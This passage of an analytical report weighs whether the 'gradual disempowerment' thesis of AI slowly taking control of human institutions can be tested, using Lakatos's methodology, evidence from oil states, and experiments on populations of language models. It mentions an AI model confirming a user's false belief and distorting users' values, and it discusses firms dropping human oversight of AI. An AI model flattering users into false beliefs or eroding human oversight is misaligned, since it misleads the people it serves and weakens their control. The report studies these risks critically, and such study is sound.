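Hegemony theorists lacked a sign that people's judgement had been captured that didn't depend on whether those people were content. The study supplies one for some beliefs. If Claude confirms a man's false belief that his neighbour works for the secret police, the man is wrong even if he enjoyed the conversation. But the beliefs most often at risk were about other people's thoughts and feelings, which a model can seldom check when it reads only one person's account.

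For actions, the main marker is the user's own regret. This avoids Hay's charge of condescension, because the user decides that the message was a mistake. But people also regret messages they wrote without help, and the study doesn't measure how often similar people do, so it can't show that Claude made matters worse. It also looks at each conversation separately, so it misses anyone who feels regret later and doesn't return to say so. Sharma and colleagues therefore think their figures for actual disempowerment are probably a lower bound.

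Value judgements are closest to what Lukes had in mind, and they raise the same problem. Sharma and colleagues warn that finding no distorted judgements in December isn't evidence that there were none, since people can lose touch with their values without noticing. That warning is too strong, because if finding such cases would have supported the worry, finding none has to count against it at least a little.

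How much this silence counts as evidence depends on how many affected users would have spoken up. Suppose one in 100 would have done so in the same conversation, and the model would have detected every such remark. If one in 5,000 of the 1.5 million conversations had distorted a user's values, there would have been 300 such conversations and about three remarks. The chance of finding none would have been only about 5%, so the true rate is probably lower than one in 5,000. But if only one affected user in 10,000 would have spoken up, the same silence makes only rates above about one in 50 unlikely, and nobody knows which estimate of how many would speak up is closer to the truth.

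An experiment could do better by varying the influence, much as Gaventa looked for moments when power weakened. Researchers could ask people facing a difficult personal decision to write down what matters to them, then randomly assign each person to an assistant that gives verdicts or one that only helps them set out their own reasons. Some months later, with no assistant present, everyone would read the best case for each option and say whether they stood by their choice. If those who had received verdicts disowned their choices more often, that would be evidence that the verdicts had overridden their judgement. If they didn't, the claim would lose support, at least for that kind of advice.

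A defender of the claim could answer that the verdicts had changed the values people used when they looked back. This is possible, and researchers can check it against the statements people wrote at the start. A change wouldn't prove capture, because good advice also changes minds. Researchers would have to examine whether the assistant had given sound reasons or had misled and flattered people. But if the two groups' values had changed in the same way, a defender who still said that the verdicts had captured people's judgement would have to name another difference to look for.

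## Lakatos: does the theory predict new facts or only absorb old ones?

When a prediction fails and a defender of the theory names a different sign to look for, the defender may be improving the theory or just protecting it. The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed telling the two apart by judging a series of such changes, because a single change rarely shows which it is.

Lakatos had been a Stalinist in Hungary, and later wanted a standard for science that would exclude Soviet Marxism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016). But he thought Popper's standard would also exclude good theories. If the Earth goes round the Sun, as Copernicus claimed in 1543, nearby stars should seem to shift slightly against distant ones during the year. Nobody could detect this shift until 1838, by which time astronomers had long accepted Copernicus's theory. Astronomers in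 1600 would have been foolish to give it up because of a prediction their instruments were too crude to check.

### How the test works

Lakatos used the term "research programme" for a series of theories that share the same central ideas. Supporters decide not to give up these ideas, which he called the hard core. When a prediction fails, they can instead change other assumptions, which he called the protective belt.

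*Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (Lakatos, 1968) illustrates this with an imaginary planet that strays from the path predicted by Newton's laws. An astronomer suggests that a small, unknown planet is pulling it off course, and builds a bigger telescope to look for it. When the telescope finds nothing, the astronomer suggests that a cloud of dust is hiding the unknown planet, and sends a satellite to look for the cloud. When the satellite finds no cloud, the astronomer blames its instruments. The astronomer never questions Newton's laws, which are the hard core of the research programme.

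Each of this astronomer's excuses makes a new claim that could turn out to be wrong, about a planet in a certain place or a cloud of a certain kind. A change to a theory is theoretically progressive if the new version predicts something the old one didn't, and empirically progressive if some of those new predictions turn out to be true. A change that only reconciles the theory with an awkward result is degenerating. A crude example would be to say that all bodies obey Newton's laws except for seventeen.

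Lakatos asks that each new version of a theory predict more than the last, and that the additional predictions occasionally come true. If the astronomer found no small planet, no cloud and no fault in the instruments, the theory would have kept making new predictions, but none of them would have been confirmed.

Chemists were in roughly this position for about a century. In 1815 William Prout claimed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. He knew of many exceptions and blamed impure samples, so his followers tried to purify the elements better. Chlorine still measured about 35.5, and in 1860 Jean Stas concluded that Prout's idea had no foundation. After 1910 Ernest Rutherford's school worked out that atoms of different weights can behave identically in every chemical reaction. About three quarters of the atoms in ordinary chlorine have weight 35 and the rest have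 weight 37, which averages 35.5. Prout's followers were right that chlorine was a mixture, but no chemical method could have separated it.

A good programme also has a plan for its own improvement, which Lakatos calls its positive heuristic. Newton began with a single planet, treated as a point, going round a fixed sun. He knew this was false, and went on to let the sun move, give the planets a size and add their pull on each other. He made these changes for theoretical reasons and could foresee most of them from the start, so they weren't rescues. A theorist who lists the simplifications in the first version makes it much easier for others to recognise a rescue later.

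Passing this test doesn't make a theory true. Lakatos considered Newton's theory of gravity possibly the most successful research programme ever, but it still predicted Mercury's orbit incorrectly.

### What counts as new

At first Lakatos counted a prediction as new only if nobody already knew the fact and no rival theory predicted it. Edmond Halley's use of Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet meets this standard. But astronomers had known about the oddity in Mercury's orbit for decades before Einstein explained it, so by this rule Einstein would have earned no credit for one of his best results. Lakatos later accepted an amendment from his colleague Elie Zahar, under which a known fact can count as new if no rival predicts it and the theorist didn't design the theory's hard core to explain it.

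Zahar's rule is fairer but harder to apply, because someone has to find out which facts the theorist had in mind when building the theory. The rule matters a great deal in social theory, where nearly everyone starts from well-known history. Kulveit and colleagues built their case partly on the stability of labour's share of output and on the politics of oil states, so neither can count as a successful prediction.

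Lakatos's standard example of degeneration was Marxism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he credited early Marxists with boldly predicting that workers would become poorer, that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrial society, and that socialist countries would have no conflicts of interest with each other. All of these predictions failed, and Marxists explained each failure afterwards, for instance by saying that imperialism had raised workers' living standards.

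Coming late doesn't by itself make that explanation a rescue. If European workers were comfortable because of the colonies, their living standards should have fallen once the colonies became independent. A Marxist who had predicted this would have made a theoretically progressive change, but not an empirically progressive one, since western European living standards went on rising.

A programme can also degenerate while its members are productive. Lakatos accused the philosopher Rudolf Carnap of this. Carnap wanted to show how facts can partly confirm scientific theories, and ended up with technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Each paper solved a problem, but increasingly one that earlier papers had created. Researchers on collective misalignment could easily do the same if they spent ten years refining indices of human influence and never used one to predict anything.

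### How long to wait

Lakatos lets a programme have bad periods, because it may recover, but he doesn't say how long they may last. In *Consolations for the Specialist*, the philosopher Paul Feyerabend points out that without a time limit, nobody knows when to apply the standard. He adds that if there is a limit, the programme's supporters can raise the same objection that Lakatos raised against Popper's hasty refutations: "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?"

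For example, in 1974 Peter Urbach, a member of Lakatos's circle, argued with his encouragement that explaining group differences in IQ by environment was a degenerating programme compared with explaining them by heredity. The environmental programme took the lead in 1987, when James Flynn published evidence of large gains in IQ between generations of the same populations. Heredity couldn't explain those gains, because the children and grandchildren were genetically much like the people they outscored.

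Lakatos replied that he was offering appraisal, not advice. A philosopher can say that a programme is doing badly, but scientists may continue with it if they admit that it is. Feyerabend thought this reply conceded the point. He compared it to a state whose police may call people criminals but can never arrest anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the problem as still open.

I don't expect logic alone to supply a time limit, but people who have to make a decision can set one. A foundation with money for five years of research needs to know which available programme looks most promising now and what it would lose by choosing wrongly, not whether a programme will ever recover. It may choose wrongly, as anyone who followed Urbach's advice would have done, so it is sensible to keep a few people working on the unpopular option. The theory itself may also imply a limit. If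 a theorist says that institutions stop listening within about ten years of no longer needing people, and they are still listening after thirty, that should count heavily against that version of the theory.

### Do states balance against power?

Political scientists have already argued about whether a structural theory passes Lakatos's test. Realists in international relations hold that states have to look after their own security because no world government protects them. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz argued that this leads to balances of power. When one state becomes too strong, others tend to arm or form alliances against it, and a balance can result even if none of them wants one. Like the claims about collective misalignment, Waltz's theory explains an outcome by how the actors are arranged rather than by what any of them intends.

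John Vasquez (1997), in *The Realist Paradigm and Degenerative versus Progressive Research Programs*, argued that research on balancing was degenerating. Many states in history didn't balance, and realists had developed several new versions of the theory. Stephen Walt proposed that states balance against threats, which depend on distance and aggressive intentions as well as power. Randall Schweller proposed that some states join the stronger side because they hope to profit. Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder proposed that states follow reckless allies into war, as in 1914, when leaders believe attackers have the advantage, and leave the fighting to others, as in the 1930s, when leaders believe defenders do. Vasquez objected that these versions together let realists claim support from almost anything a state might do.

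The journal published replies by Waltz, Walt and the others in the same issue. Waltz denied that Walt had produced a new theory. He said his own theory was about why balances recur, and that anyone who applies it to a particular state's foreign policy naturally has to consider what its leaders find threatening. Walt replied that his version explained more than Waltz's. During the Cold War most of the rich and powerful countries sided with the United States, although the American side was already stronger. That is puzzling if states balance against power but makes sense if they found the Soviet Union more threatening.

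Those alliances were already known when Walt wrote, so they wouldn't count as new under Lakatos's original rule. They might count under Zahar's rule, since Walt developed his theory mostly from alliances in the Middle East.

Much of the dispute was about which theories belonged to one programme. Vasquez treated the new versions as successive defences of a single realist theory, while his critics treated them as competing theories that shared some assumptions, just as two biologists can both accept evolution and disagree about why peacocks have long tails. If the critics are right, Schweller's and Walt's theories can contradict each other without either protecting the other from refutation.

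Vasquez was right about people who defend realism as a whole by pointing to whichever version fits the evidence. But his charge is much weaker against Walt alone. Walt's theory would be in doubt if states regularly ignored an aggressive neighbour and allied against a stronger but distant and peaceful power, provided that researchers measured the threat separately rather than inferring it from the alliances. In fairness, realists who count Walt's successes in favour of realism also have to count his failures against it.

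Waltz's own version had a different weakness. In a 2000 essay, he wrote that other states would eventually balance against the United States, which had had no equal since the Soviet Union collapsed, but that the theory couldn't predict when. His prediction is as hard to refute as the undated claim that AI will eventually take control.

### After a registered prediction fails

The realists were arguing about predictions that nobody had written down in an agreed form. Consciousness researchers tried to avoid this problem by having supporters of two rival theories agree in advance on what would count against each theory. The Cogitate Consortium (2025) published the results in Nature as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

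Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a system affect each other as a whole. Its supporters expected the back of the brain to matter most. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when a network broadcasts it widely through the brain. Its supporters expected the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, to play an important role, with a short burst of activity whenever the content of experience changes.

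The consortium studied 256 people, and the members who ran the tests were not committed to either theory. Each participant saw faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for half a second, one second or one and a half seconds, and watched for certain target images. The researchers scanned 120 people with functional MRI and recorded magnetic signals from the brains of another 102. The remaining 34 were patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The design let the researchers check whether brain activity lasted as long as the image did, and whether anything happened in the brain when the image vanished.

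| Theory | Registered prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated information | Areas at the back of the brain respond for as long as the image is visible | Found in some areas |
| Integrated information | Those areas stay synchronised with each other for as long as the image is visible | Not found |
| Global workspace | The prefrontal cortex carries information about what the person sees | Found for some features, such as the type of image, but not for others |
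| Global workspace | The prefrontal cortex becomes active again when the image vanishes | Mostly not found |

Neither side gave up its theory. Supporters of integrated information theory answered that the electrodes covered too little of the relevant areas to rule out synchrony. Supporters of the workspace theory answered that participants had no reason to attend to the moment an image vanished, so they may not have been conscious of it.

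Both answers change the protective belt and leave the hard core alone. Whether they are rescues depends on what the supporters do next. The answer about electrodes predicts that researchers will find the synchrony in patients with better coverage. The answer about attention predicts a burst of activity if participants have to press a button when the image vanishes. Researchers can test both predictions. If nobody does, or if the predictions fail and the supporters find another reason, the changes will look much more like excuses.

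In September 2023, after the consortium had presented its first results, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. One of their complaints was that the experiment had tested predictions with little logical connection to the theory's core. If so, the results could neither support the core nor count against it. The theory's supporters had accepted the predictions, but the agreement didn't settle how much of the theory depended on them. A similar agreement about collective misalignment would have to specify, for each prediction, whether a failure would count against the core or only against a particular version of the theory.

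One experiment is unlikely to end the argument. Lakatos points out that experiments usually seem decisive only in hindsight. Thomas Young claimed in 1802 that his double-slit experiment settled whether light consists of waves or particles. Others agreed only much later, after Augustin-Jean Fresnel had developed the wave theory further and supporters of the particle theory had failed to make similar progress.

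### Gradual disempowerment as a research programme

This report divides Kulveit and colleagues' argument into a hard core and a protective belt. They don't make this division themselves and might prefer a different one.

The hard core would be that institutions serve people largely because they need people to take part, and that they serve people less well as that need declines. The summary of *Gradual Disempowerment* makes a stronger claim, attributing the stability of the present arrangement "only" to the need for human participation. The weaker wording is easier to defend because elections, law and habit probably also help keep institutions serving people, and the paper's own list of claims gives deliberate human action a role.

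Supporters of even the weaker version have to specify whose participation matters, because states pay pensions to people who will never work again. A supporter could answer that pensioners vote, or that younger workers expect to grow old. These answers lead to different predictions about a country where AI does most of the work but everyone still votes. We would expect the state to keep serving its citizens if votes are enough to keep it responsive, but not if it also has to need their labour or taxes.

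The belt would contain assumptions about:

- how fast AI replaces people, and whether this happens first in the economy, the state or culture
- how long an institution goes on serving people after it stops needing them
- how strongly courts, unions and elections resist the change
- how to measure people's influence
- why organisations replace people in the first place.

On the last of these, Kulveit and colleagues suggest several incentives. Firms that insist on strict human oversight may lose to firms that don't. AI systems can be copied, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers must also pay payroll contributions and follow safety rules for human workers, but face few comparable burdens when they use AI. A government could remove this incentive by taxing and regulating AI more heavily. If firms then went on replacing people just as fast, supporters would have to revise this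 part of the belt, but the core would be unaffected.

Another of the suggested incentives gives a prediction that researchers could check fairly soon. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in human skills once they think AI will take over a task, even before it can. So fewer people should train for such jobs while there is still plenty of work in them. This prediction is useful, but it wouldn't count for much by Lakatos's standard, because any economist would expect people to avoid training for a job they think will disappear. A more distinctive prediction would be that governments become less responsive to citizens as they come to depend less on their work and taxes, even where public services are improving. People who think good services are a sign of a responsive government wouldn't expect that.

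Oil states already provide some evidence about the theory's hard core, but most of the assumptions in its protective belt can't be tested until there is evidence about AI itself.

Supporters also need a plan for improving the programme, like Newton's. They could begin with a single institution, such as a tax office, and assume that nothing else changes. Next they could add resistance from courts and unions, and then the effects of institutions on each other. If they announced this order now, critics couldn't call adding courts in the second version a rescue.

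### Progress and rescue

Some failures that the programme might face, and ways in which supporters might respond, are set out below.

| What was predicted but didn't happen | A change that predicts something new | A change that only rescues the thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Town councils ignore residents more often once AI does most of the office work | The towns could still rehire their staff, so residents will lose influence first where rehiring has become impossible | The effect will take longer |
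| Workers' share of national income falls | Union contracts kept wages up, so the share will fall industry by industry as the contracts expire | The real loss was always cultural |
| Governments cut benefits for people whose taxes they no longer need | Courts protected the benefits, so the cuts will come first in countries where courts can't overrule the government | Generous benefits keep people docile, so they are a sign of disempowerment too |

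The changes in the middle column are only theoretically progressive until someone collects the data. If the contracts expire and the share still doesn't fall, supporters will have to explain a second failed prediction.

A change in the last column can move to the middle one. "The effect will take longer" is a rescue if a supporter says nothing more. But the supporter might add that councils keep their habits until the officials who remember the old system retire, in about twenty years. This predicts that councils with younger officials will change sooner, which researchers could check long before then.

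Vasquez's complaint about realism could also apply to gradual disempowerment. One supporter might say that the outcome depends on rehiring, another that it depends on courts, and a third that it depends on unions. Each theory might be testable, but with enough of them in circulation, at least one will fit whatever happens, and supporters could point to that one. To avoid this, they would have to let some versions fail and acknowledge the failures.

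Supporters of gradual disempowerment would also have to decide what belongs to the programme. The policy paper *Memetic Capture* claims that recommendation algorithms have already misaligned culture. If supporters would count good evidence for this claim as a success for the programme, they should also count evidence against it as a failure. They could reasonably leave the paper out, because the harm it describes doesn't depend on culture needing people less, but they should decide before they know how the evidence turns out.

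### A rival programme

Lakatos judged research programmes against each other, and gradual disempowerment has a suitable rival. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, much as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting organisations to use those products well. The last step is slow because people have to change how they work. Factory owners, for example, needed decades to benefit much from electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking that they do it.

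Many outcomes wouldn't favour either programme. Slow adoption fits both, because Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual process and speed belongs to the protective belt. Rising inequality or weaker democracy wouldn't count much against Narayanan and Kapoor either, since they list both among the risks of AI as a normal technology.

The two programmes disagree about human oversight. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict oversight to be at a significant disadvantage, possibly until they can no longer compete. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to have good reasons to keep AI under control, because poorly controlled systems make expensive mistakes. Researchers could compare insurers that have a person approve every large claim with insurers that let AI decide. It would favour Kulveit and colleagues if the insurers with human approval steadily lost customers to the others,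 even after counting the cost of errors and lawsuits, and it would favour Narayanan and Kapoor if those insurers kept their customers for years while AI kept improving.

Such a comparison could mislead, because careful insurers might also be better run in other ways. It would be more convincing if a law required human approval only at insurers above a certain size, because researchers could then compare those just above and just below that size.

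They also disagree about work. If AI can do almost any mental task better and more cheaply than people, Kulveit and colleagues expect labour's share of output to fall gradually towards zero. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move into supervising AI. Occupations in which AI can already do nearly all of the old tasks would be a good test. If total pay there holds up because people are now paid to direct and check the AI, that would support the normal-technology view. If these supervisory jobs appear but AI then takes them over too, that would support the disempowerment thesis.

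Neither comparison directly tests the hard core of gradual disempowerment. People might lose their place in companies and still live under a government that serves them well. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument suggests that ordinary laws and elections can keep a government responsive even if it needs people less, but it doesn't strictly imply this. Researchers should ask Narayanan and Kapoor what they would predict before using government responsiveness as a test between the programmes.

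The same test applies to the normal-technology view. Suppose hospitals hand most diagnoses to AI within three years and stop having doctors check them. A defender could say that diagnosis turned out to be unusually easy to hand over. This would be an ad hoc rescue unless the defender also said which tasks are harder and predicted that doctors would keep those for much longer.

### Whether there is a record to score

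Both programmes date from 2025, so there is very little track record to assess. Lakatos's test compares successive versions of a theory, and *Gradual Disempowerment* is a first version. It makes mostly conditional claims without dates, and none of its predictions has clearly failed or succeeded yet. The spread of AI through offices doesn't count as a success, because nearly everyone expected it.

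It is therefore too early to call gradual disempowerment either progressive or degenerating. Lakatos thought critics should treat young programmes leniently, which seems right. But leniency is a reason to let people keep working on an idea, not to believe it. A government that acts on the thesis now is relying on the argument for it and on what history suggests about its core.

The comparison of insurers could probably give a first result within a few years. Testing whether states stop listening to people they don't need could take decades, because no state yet depends on AI to that extent. So for a long time there may be good evidence about why organisations replace people, but hardly any about what institutions do to people who have been replaced. Supporters will be tempted to count successful predictions about replacement as evidence for their claims about what happens afterwards.

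## Oil states as a test of one link in the argument

Kulveit and colleagues claim that a government responds less to its citizens when it needs their money less, and they use oil states to illustrate this. Some governments have relied on oil revenue for decades, so researchers can test the claim now, before any government relies on taxes from AI companies. If the claim is false for oil states, one step in the disempowerment argument becomes doubtful.

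Similarly, engineers can't subject a bridge to a hundred-year flood, but they can test a sample of its steel. If the steel is weak, the bridge is probably unsafe, but strong steel doesn't rule out failure for another reason.

Kulveit and colleagues treat oil states as an established example, but the evidence may be weaker than they assumed.

### From oil money to unresponsive government

A rentier state gets much of its income from outside payments, such as oil revenue, rather than from taxing its people. Hussein Mahdavy gave the term this meaning in 1970, and Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the idea in a book they edited in 1987. Ross (2001) sets out the reasoning in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, roughly as follows.

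1. The government receives money that doesn't depend on most citizens' work.
2. It therefore taxes them lightly or not at all.
3. People who pay little tax have less reason to demand a say in how the government spends its money.
4. A government that faces few such demands pays less attention to what people want.

Any of these steps could fail. The third step comes from studies of early modern England and France, where people demanded representation when their rulers tried to raise taxes. The political scientist John Waterbury doubted that it applied to the Middle East, where he found that heavy taxation had led to revolts but not to pressure for democracy.

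Oil could also weaken democracy in ways that don't involve taxes, and Ross lists several. A rich government can buy support with jobs and subsidies, keep independent groups from forming, or spend more on soldiers and police. Growth from oil may also fail to move people into the skilled jobs that give them bargaining power. So even if every oil state were a dictatorship, the step about taxes might still be false.

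Ross said that specialists on the Middle East had not put their claims in falsifiable terms. Nearly all the governments they studied had been authoritarian since independence, so there was hardly any variation in democracy for oil to explain. He also cited Gwenn Okruhlik's complaint that scholars used the term "rentier state" so broadly that it no longer meant anything definite.

### Oil and democracy in 113 countries

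Ross tested the theory more widely with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He scored each country from 0 for a complete autocracy to 10 for a full democracy, and measured its dependence on oil by the value of its fuel exports as a share of the economy. He then checked whether oil helped predict a country's score after accounting for its score five years earlier, its income, the Muslim share of its population and whether it was one of the established industrial countries.

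Oil exports did go with less democracy. By his estimate, a country as dependent on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait, where fuel exports were worth about 45% of the economy, would lose 1.5 points on the democracy scale because of its oil. Mineral exports had a similar effect, but farm exports did not. The theory predicts this difference, because mines and oil wells employ few people and bring money to the state, while farms employ many and the money mostly goes to private growers. If farm exports had also gone with less democracy, the cause would more likely have been dependence on raw materials in general.

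The evidence for the step about taxes is weaker. When Ross added the share of revenue that each government raised from taxes on goods, income and profits, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17%. Low taxation might explain that part of the effect, though he calls this kind of test crude. The effect of taxes also disappeared when he allowed two or three years for it to appear instead of one. Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires a lasting loss of responsiveness, so an effect that fades this quickly gives it little support.

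### Comparing each country with its own past

Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, and any of them might explain why only one is a democracy. Statisticians often deal with this by comparing each country with itself at other times, so that anything permanent about it, such as its colonial history, can't affect the result. Ross tried this and reported in a footnote that oil had no significant effect under this method.

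Haber and Menaldo (2011) focused on this objection in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* Using data going back to 1800, they separately examined 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. As resource income rose, democracy tended to decline in eight of them and increase in 19, while the other 26 showed no clear pattern. A wider analysis of 163 countries didn't show that oil harmed democracy either.

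Andersen and Ross (2014) reply in *The Big Oil Change* that the country-by-country part of this study has no control group. Suppose a drug trial follows only patients who take the drug and finds them slightly healthier after a year. If similar patients who didn't take it recovered completely, the drug probably did harm. Likewise, oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other states became much more so. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of those producing at least $100 worth per person a year.

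This reply doesn't rebut the wider analysis, which did include countries without oil. Andersen and Ross object to the dates used in that analysis. No country produced any oil between 1800 and 1860, and none produced $100 worth per person until 1918. Even when production grew, a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West until the late 1960s. Governments then seized the companies' assets or renegotiated their contracts. According to one estimate they cite, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

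When the effect of oil in Haber and Menaldo's own models is allowed to change around 1980, it becomes harmful to democracy in the later period. The size of the effect depends heavily on the date chosen for the break. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by about one point out of 100 if the break is in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is in 1984.

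### Whether the 1980 break is a rescue

Rentier theory was always about money that reaches the government, so there is a good reason to expect little effect while foreign companies were keeping it. This is a reply to a critic who says that Andersen and Ross saved the theory by discarding the years that didn't fit. Their explanation also makes a new prediction, as Lakatos asked of such changes, namely that countries that took control of their oil early should have fallen behind in democracy early. Andersen and Ross didn't test this, because the transfer often took five or ten years and is hard to date, and they admit that they can't prove their explanation.

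Another possible explanation is that the wave of democratisation in the 1980s and 1990s missed the Persian Gulf for reasons unrelated to oil. Six of the eleven countries that were already significant producers in 1960 and remained so are around the Gulf. Comparing each country with its own past wouldn't remove this problem, because the difference appeared only when the wave came. The models account for how democracy spreads within regions, which helps, but perhaps not enough.

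O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, used several methods for analysing changes over time and found no robust long-run effect of oil income on any of three measures of political freedom. So the dispute isn't simply about an old mistake that has since been corrected.

Oil money probably helped some autocracies survive after about 1980, but the evidence that it makes democracies less democratic is much weaker. Andersen and Ross cite studies in which oil keeps autocracies from becoming democratic but has no average effect on existing democracies. This seriously weakens oil states as evidence for the disempowerment thesis, because the thesis says that people will lose influence they now have, and the stronger evidence is about countries where people had little influence to begin with.

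### Soldiers, officials and rich democracies

A government funded by oil still needs people to guard it, collect customs duties and run its ministries. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services, and these people can refuse orders or side with a revolt. A state that used AI for this work would depend on its citizens even less than an oil state does, so AI might affect responsiveness even if oil turned out not to.

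Researchers could look for a closer match among oil states. If governments respond to their citizens because they need them, oil states that recruit their police and soldiers abroad should be less responsive than equally rich oil states that recruit their own citizens. If they aren't, that would count against the thesis. This comparison would provide stronger evidence than the general one between oil states and other states.

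In other respects, oil states may make the danger look greater than it is. Many were poor and autocratic before they found oil, while several of the countries likely to earn a lot from AI are rich democracies. Ross estimated what would happen if a country of 20 million people with no oil exports began exporting $10 billion of oil a year. It would lose 0.93 points on his ten-point scale if its initial income were $800 per person, but 0.16 points if it were $8,000.

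AI profits also differ from oil profits in their source. Unlike an oil well, an AI company can move abroad or lobby ministers, so a government that taxes AI companies may become more responsive to them. The history of the oil companies suggests that it matters who keeps the profits. If so, governments that own AI companies should become less dependent on citizens sooner than governments that tax them lightly.

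### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) is the most direct attempt to apply the oil evidence to AI. It argues that governments and companies invest in people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because they can threaten those in power by voting or rebelling. If AI does nearly all the work, the first reason disappears. The second weakens if AI also lets a government detect and suppress revolts. Schools, wages and benefits would then no longer pay for themselves, and Drago and Laine expect those in power to stop providing them.

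They think the effect will be stronger for AI than for oil. Oil runs out, so an oil state has some reason to develop other industries and train people to work in them, but a state funded by AI would have no such deadline.

*The Intelligence Curse* also gives a sign that anyone could check. Drago and Laine write that we will know the curse is taking hold when other states' revenues come to look more like those of oil states. Oil provides about 30% of Norway's government revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. In 2022, company taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies.

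This sign is easy to measure, but it covers only the first step of the chain. Norway already shows it, yet by their own account has escaped the curse. They credit its strong democracy and capable civil service, both in place before it found oil. That is plausible, and they cite research in which already fairly democratic countries avoided the political damage that oil did elsewhere. But Norway still gets about 70% of its revenue from other sources and needs its citizens' work, so its success doesn't show what a democracy would do if it needed neither.

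A better test would combine the revenue sign with Drago and Laine's prediction about spending. Suppose taxes on AI companies came to provide half of government revenue in ten countries, and after fifteen years the governments still spent as large a share of national income on schools and benefits as before. That would count against the intelligence curse, unless Drago and Laine had expected those countries' institutions to protect them. They would have to name the protected countries in advance, because otherwise they could credit good institutions wherever spending wasn't cut.

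Research on oil states shows why this is necessary. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who note that some theorists expect oil-rich rulers to pacify their people with generous welfare, while others expect rulers to neglect them. Rulers have done both. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, and each had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

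Neither result supports the theory if both would count as confirming it. Eibl and Hertog improve on this by specifying that autocrats provide welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt. An oil-rich ruler who spent generously on the poor without facing such a threat would be evidence against their account. The account also supports the broad idea that rulers serve people they need or fear, but it makes taxes look less important.

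### How far a tested link can move the forecast

To see how much studies of oil states could matter, suppose an observer is 70% confident that governments become less responsive when they need their citizens' taxes less. If this link is real, the observer thinks people have a 30% chance of losing most of their influence over government to AI. If it isn't, the observer puts the chance at 10%, since people could still lose that influence in some other way. The overall forecast is then 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 10%, or 24%.

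A study that only compares oil wealth with democracy is weak evidence about the link, because oil also pays for patronage and police. It might have a 0.7 chance of finding that oil harms democracy if the link is real, and a 0.5 chance if it isn't. A sharper study would look at governments that replaced taxes with oil money while their total income stayed the same, so that they had no more to spend on patronage or police. It might have a 0.8 chance of finding that these governments became less responsive if the link is real, and a 0.1 chance if it isn't.

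| Study | Result | New confidence in the link | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil wealth and democracy | Oil harms democracy | 77% | 25% |
| Oil wealth and democracy | No harm found | 58% | 22% |
| Oil money replaces taxes | Governments become less responsive | 95% | 29% |
| Oil money replaces taxes | No loss of responsiveness | 34% | 17% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on the exact values. A good study can change the observer's mind about the link. If it found no loss of responsiveness, Kulveit and colleagues would have to rely on other reasons why states need people, such as their labour or willingness to fight. But even complete certainty about the link would leave the forecast at 30% or 10%, because it also depends on how much work AI takes over and how strongly people resist, and no study of oil can settle either.

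## Experiments on populations of language models

Researchers can run the same population of language models a thousand times and change one thing between runs, which they can't do with a country. Several teams have run such experiments since 2024, and some call what they found collective misalignment. They mostly use the deviation definition, on which a group is misaligned if it departs from what its members' own leanings would suggest. The experiments could have shown their claims to be false, and for some models and questions they did.

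### A bias that no single agent seemed to have

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) started this line of work with a naming game. In each encounter, a program picks two agents at random, and each chooses a name from a list without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. An agent remembers only its last five encounters, and its instructions don't mention a wider population. Groups of 24 agents still settled on a single name, within about 15 rounds for most models.

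The names were single letters, and any of them would have worked equally well, but groups of agents settled on some far more often than others. To test whether individual agents preferred those letters from the start, the researchers asked agents with empty memories to choose between Q and M. Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is too close to half to rule out chance. Groups of these agents nevertheless favoured M.

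The preference appeared at the third encounter. Agents nearly always repeated a name that had just succeeded and dropped one that had just failed. An agent that played M and then Q, and failed both times because its partners played Q and then M, chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, an agent that treated them alike would have chosen Q just as often, but agents did so only 45% of the time. Differences like this made M slightly more common, so M succeeded more often, and the group drifted towards it.

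Single agents did have the bias, but only in how they responded to certain histories, which a test with an empty memory couldn't reveal. Flint Ashery and colleagues' claim that a collective bias can emerge without individual ones is true if individual bias is measured with their test. A more thorough test of one agent would have found the source of the collective bias.

The test also can't prove that agents start out neutral. A result of 50.8% is compatible with a true rate of almost 52%, and a group might magnify even that small a bias. To find out whether anything else contributes to the group's behaviour, researchers have to work out how much of it magnification alone would produce.

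### What a group would do anyway

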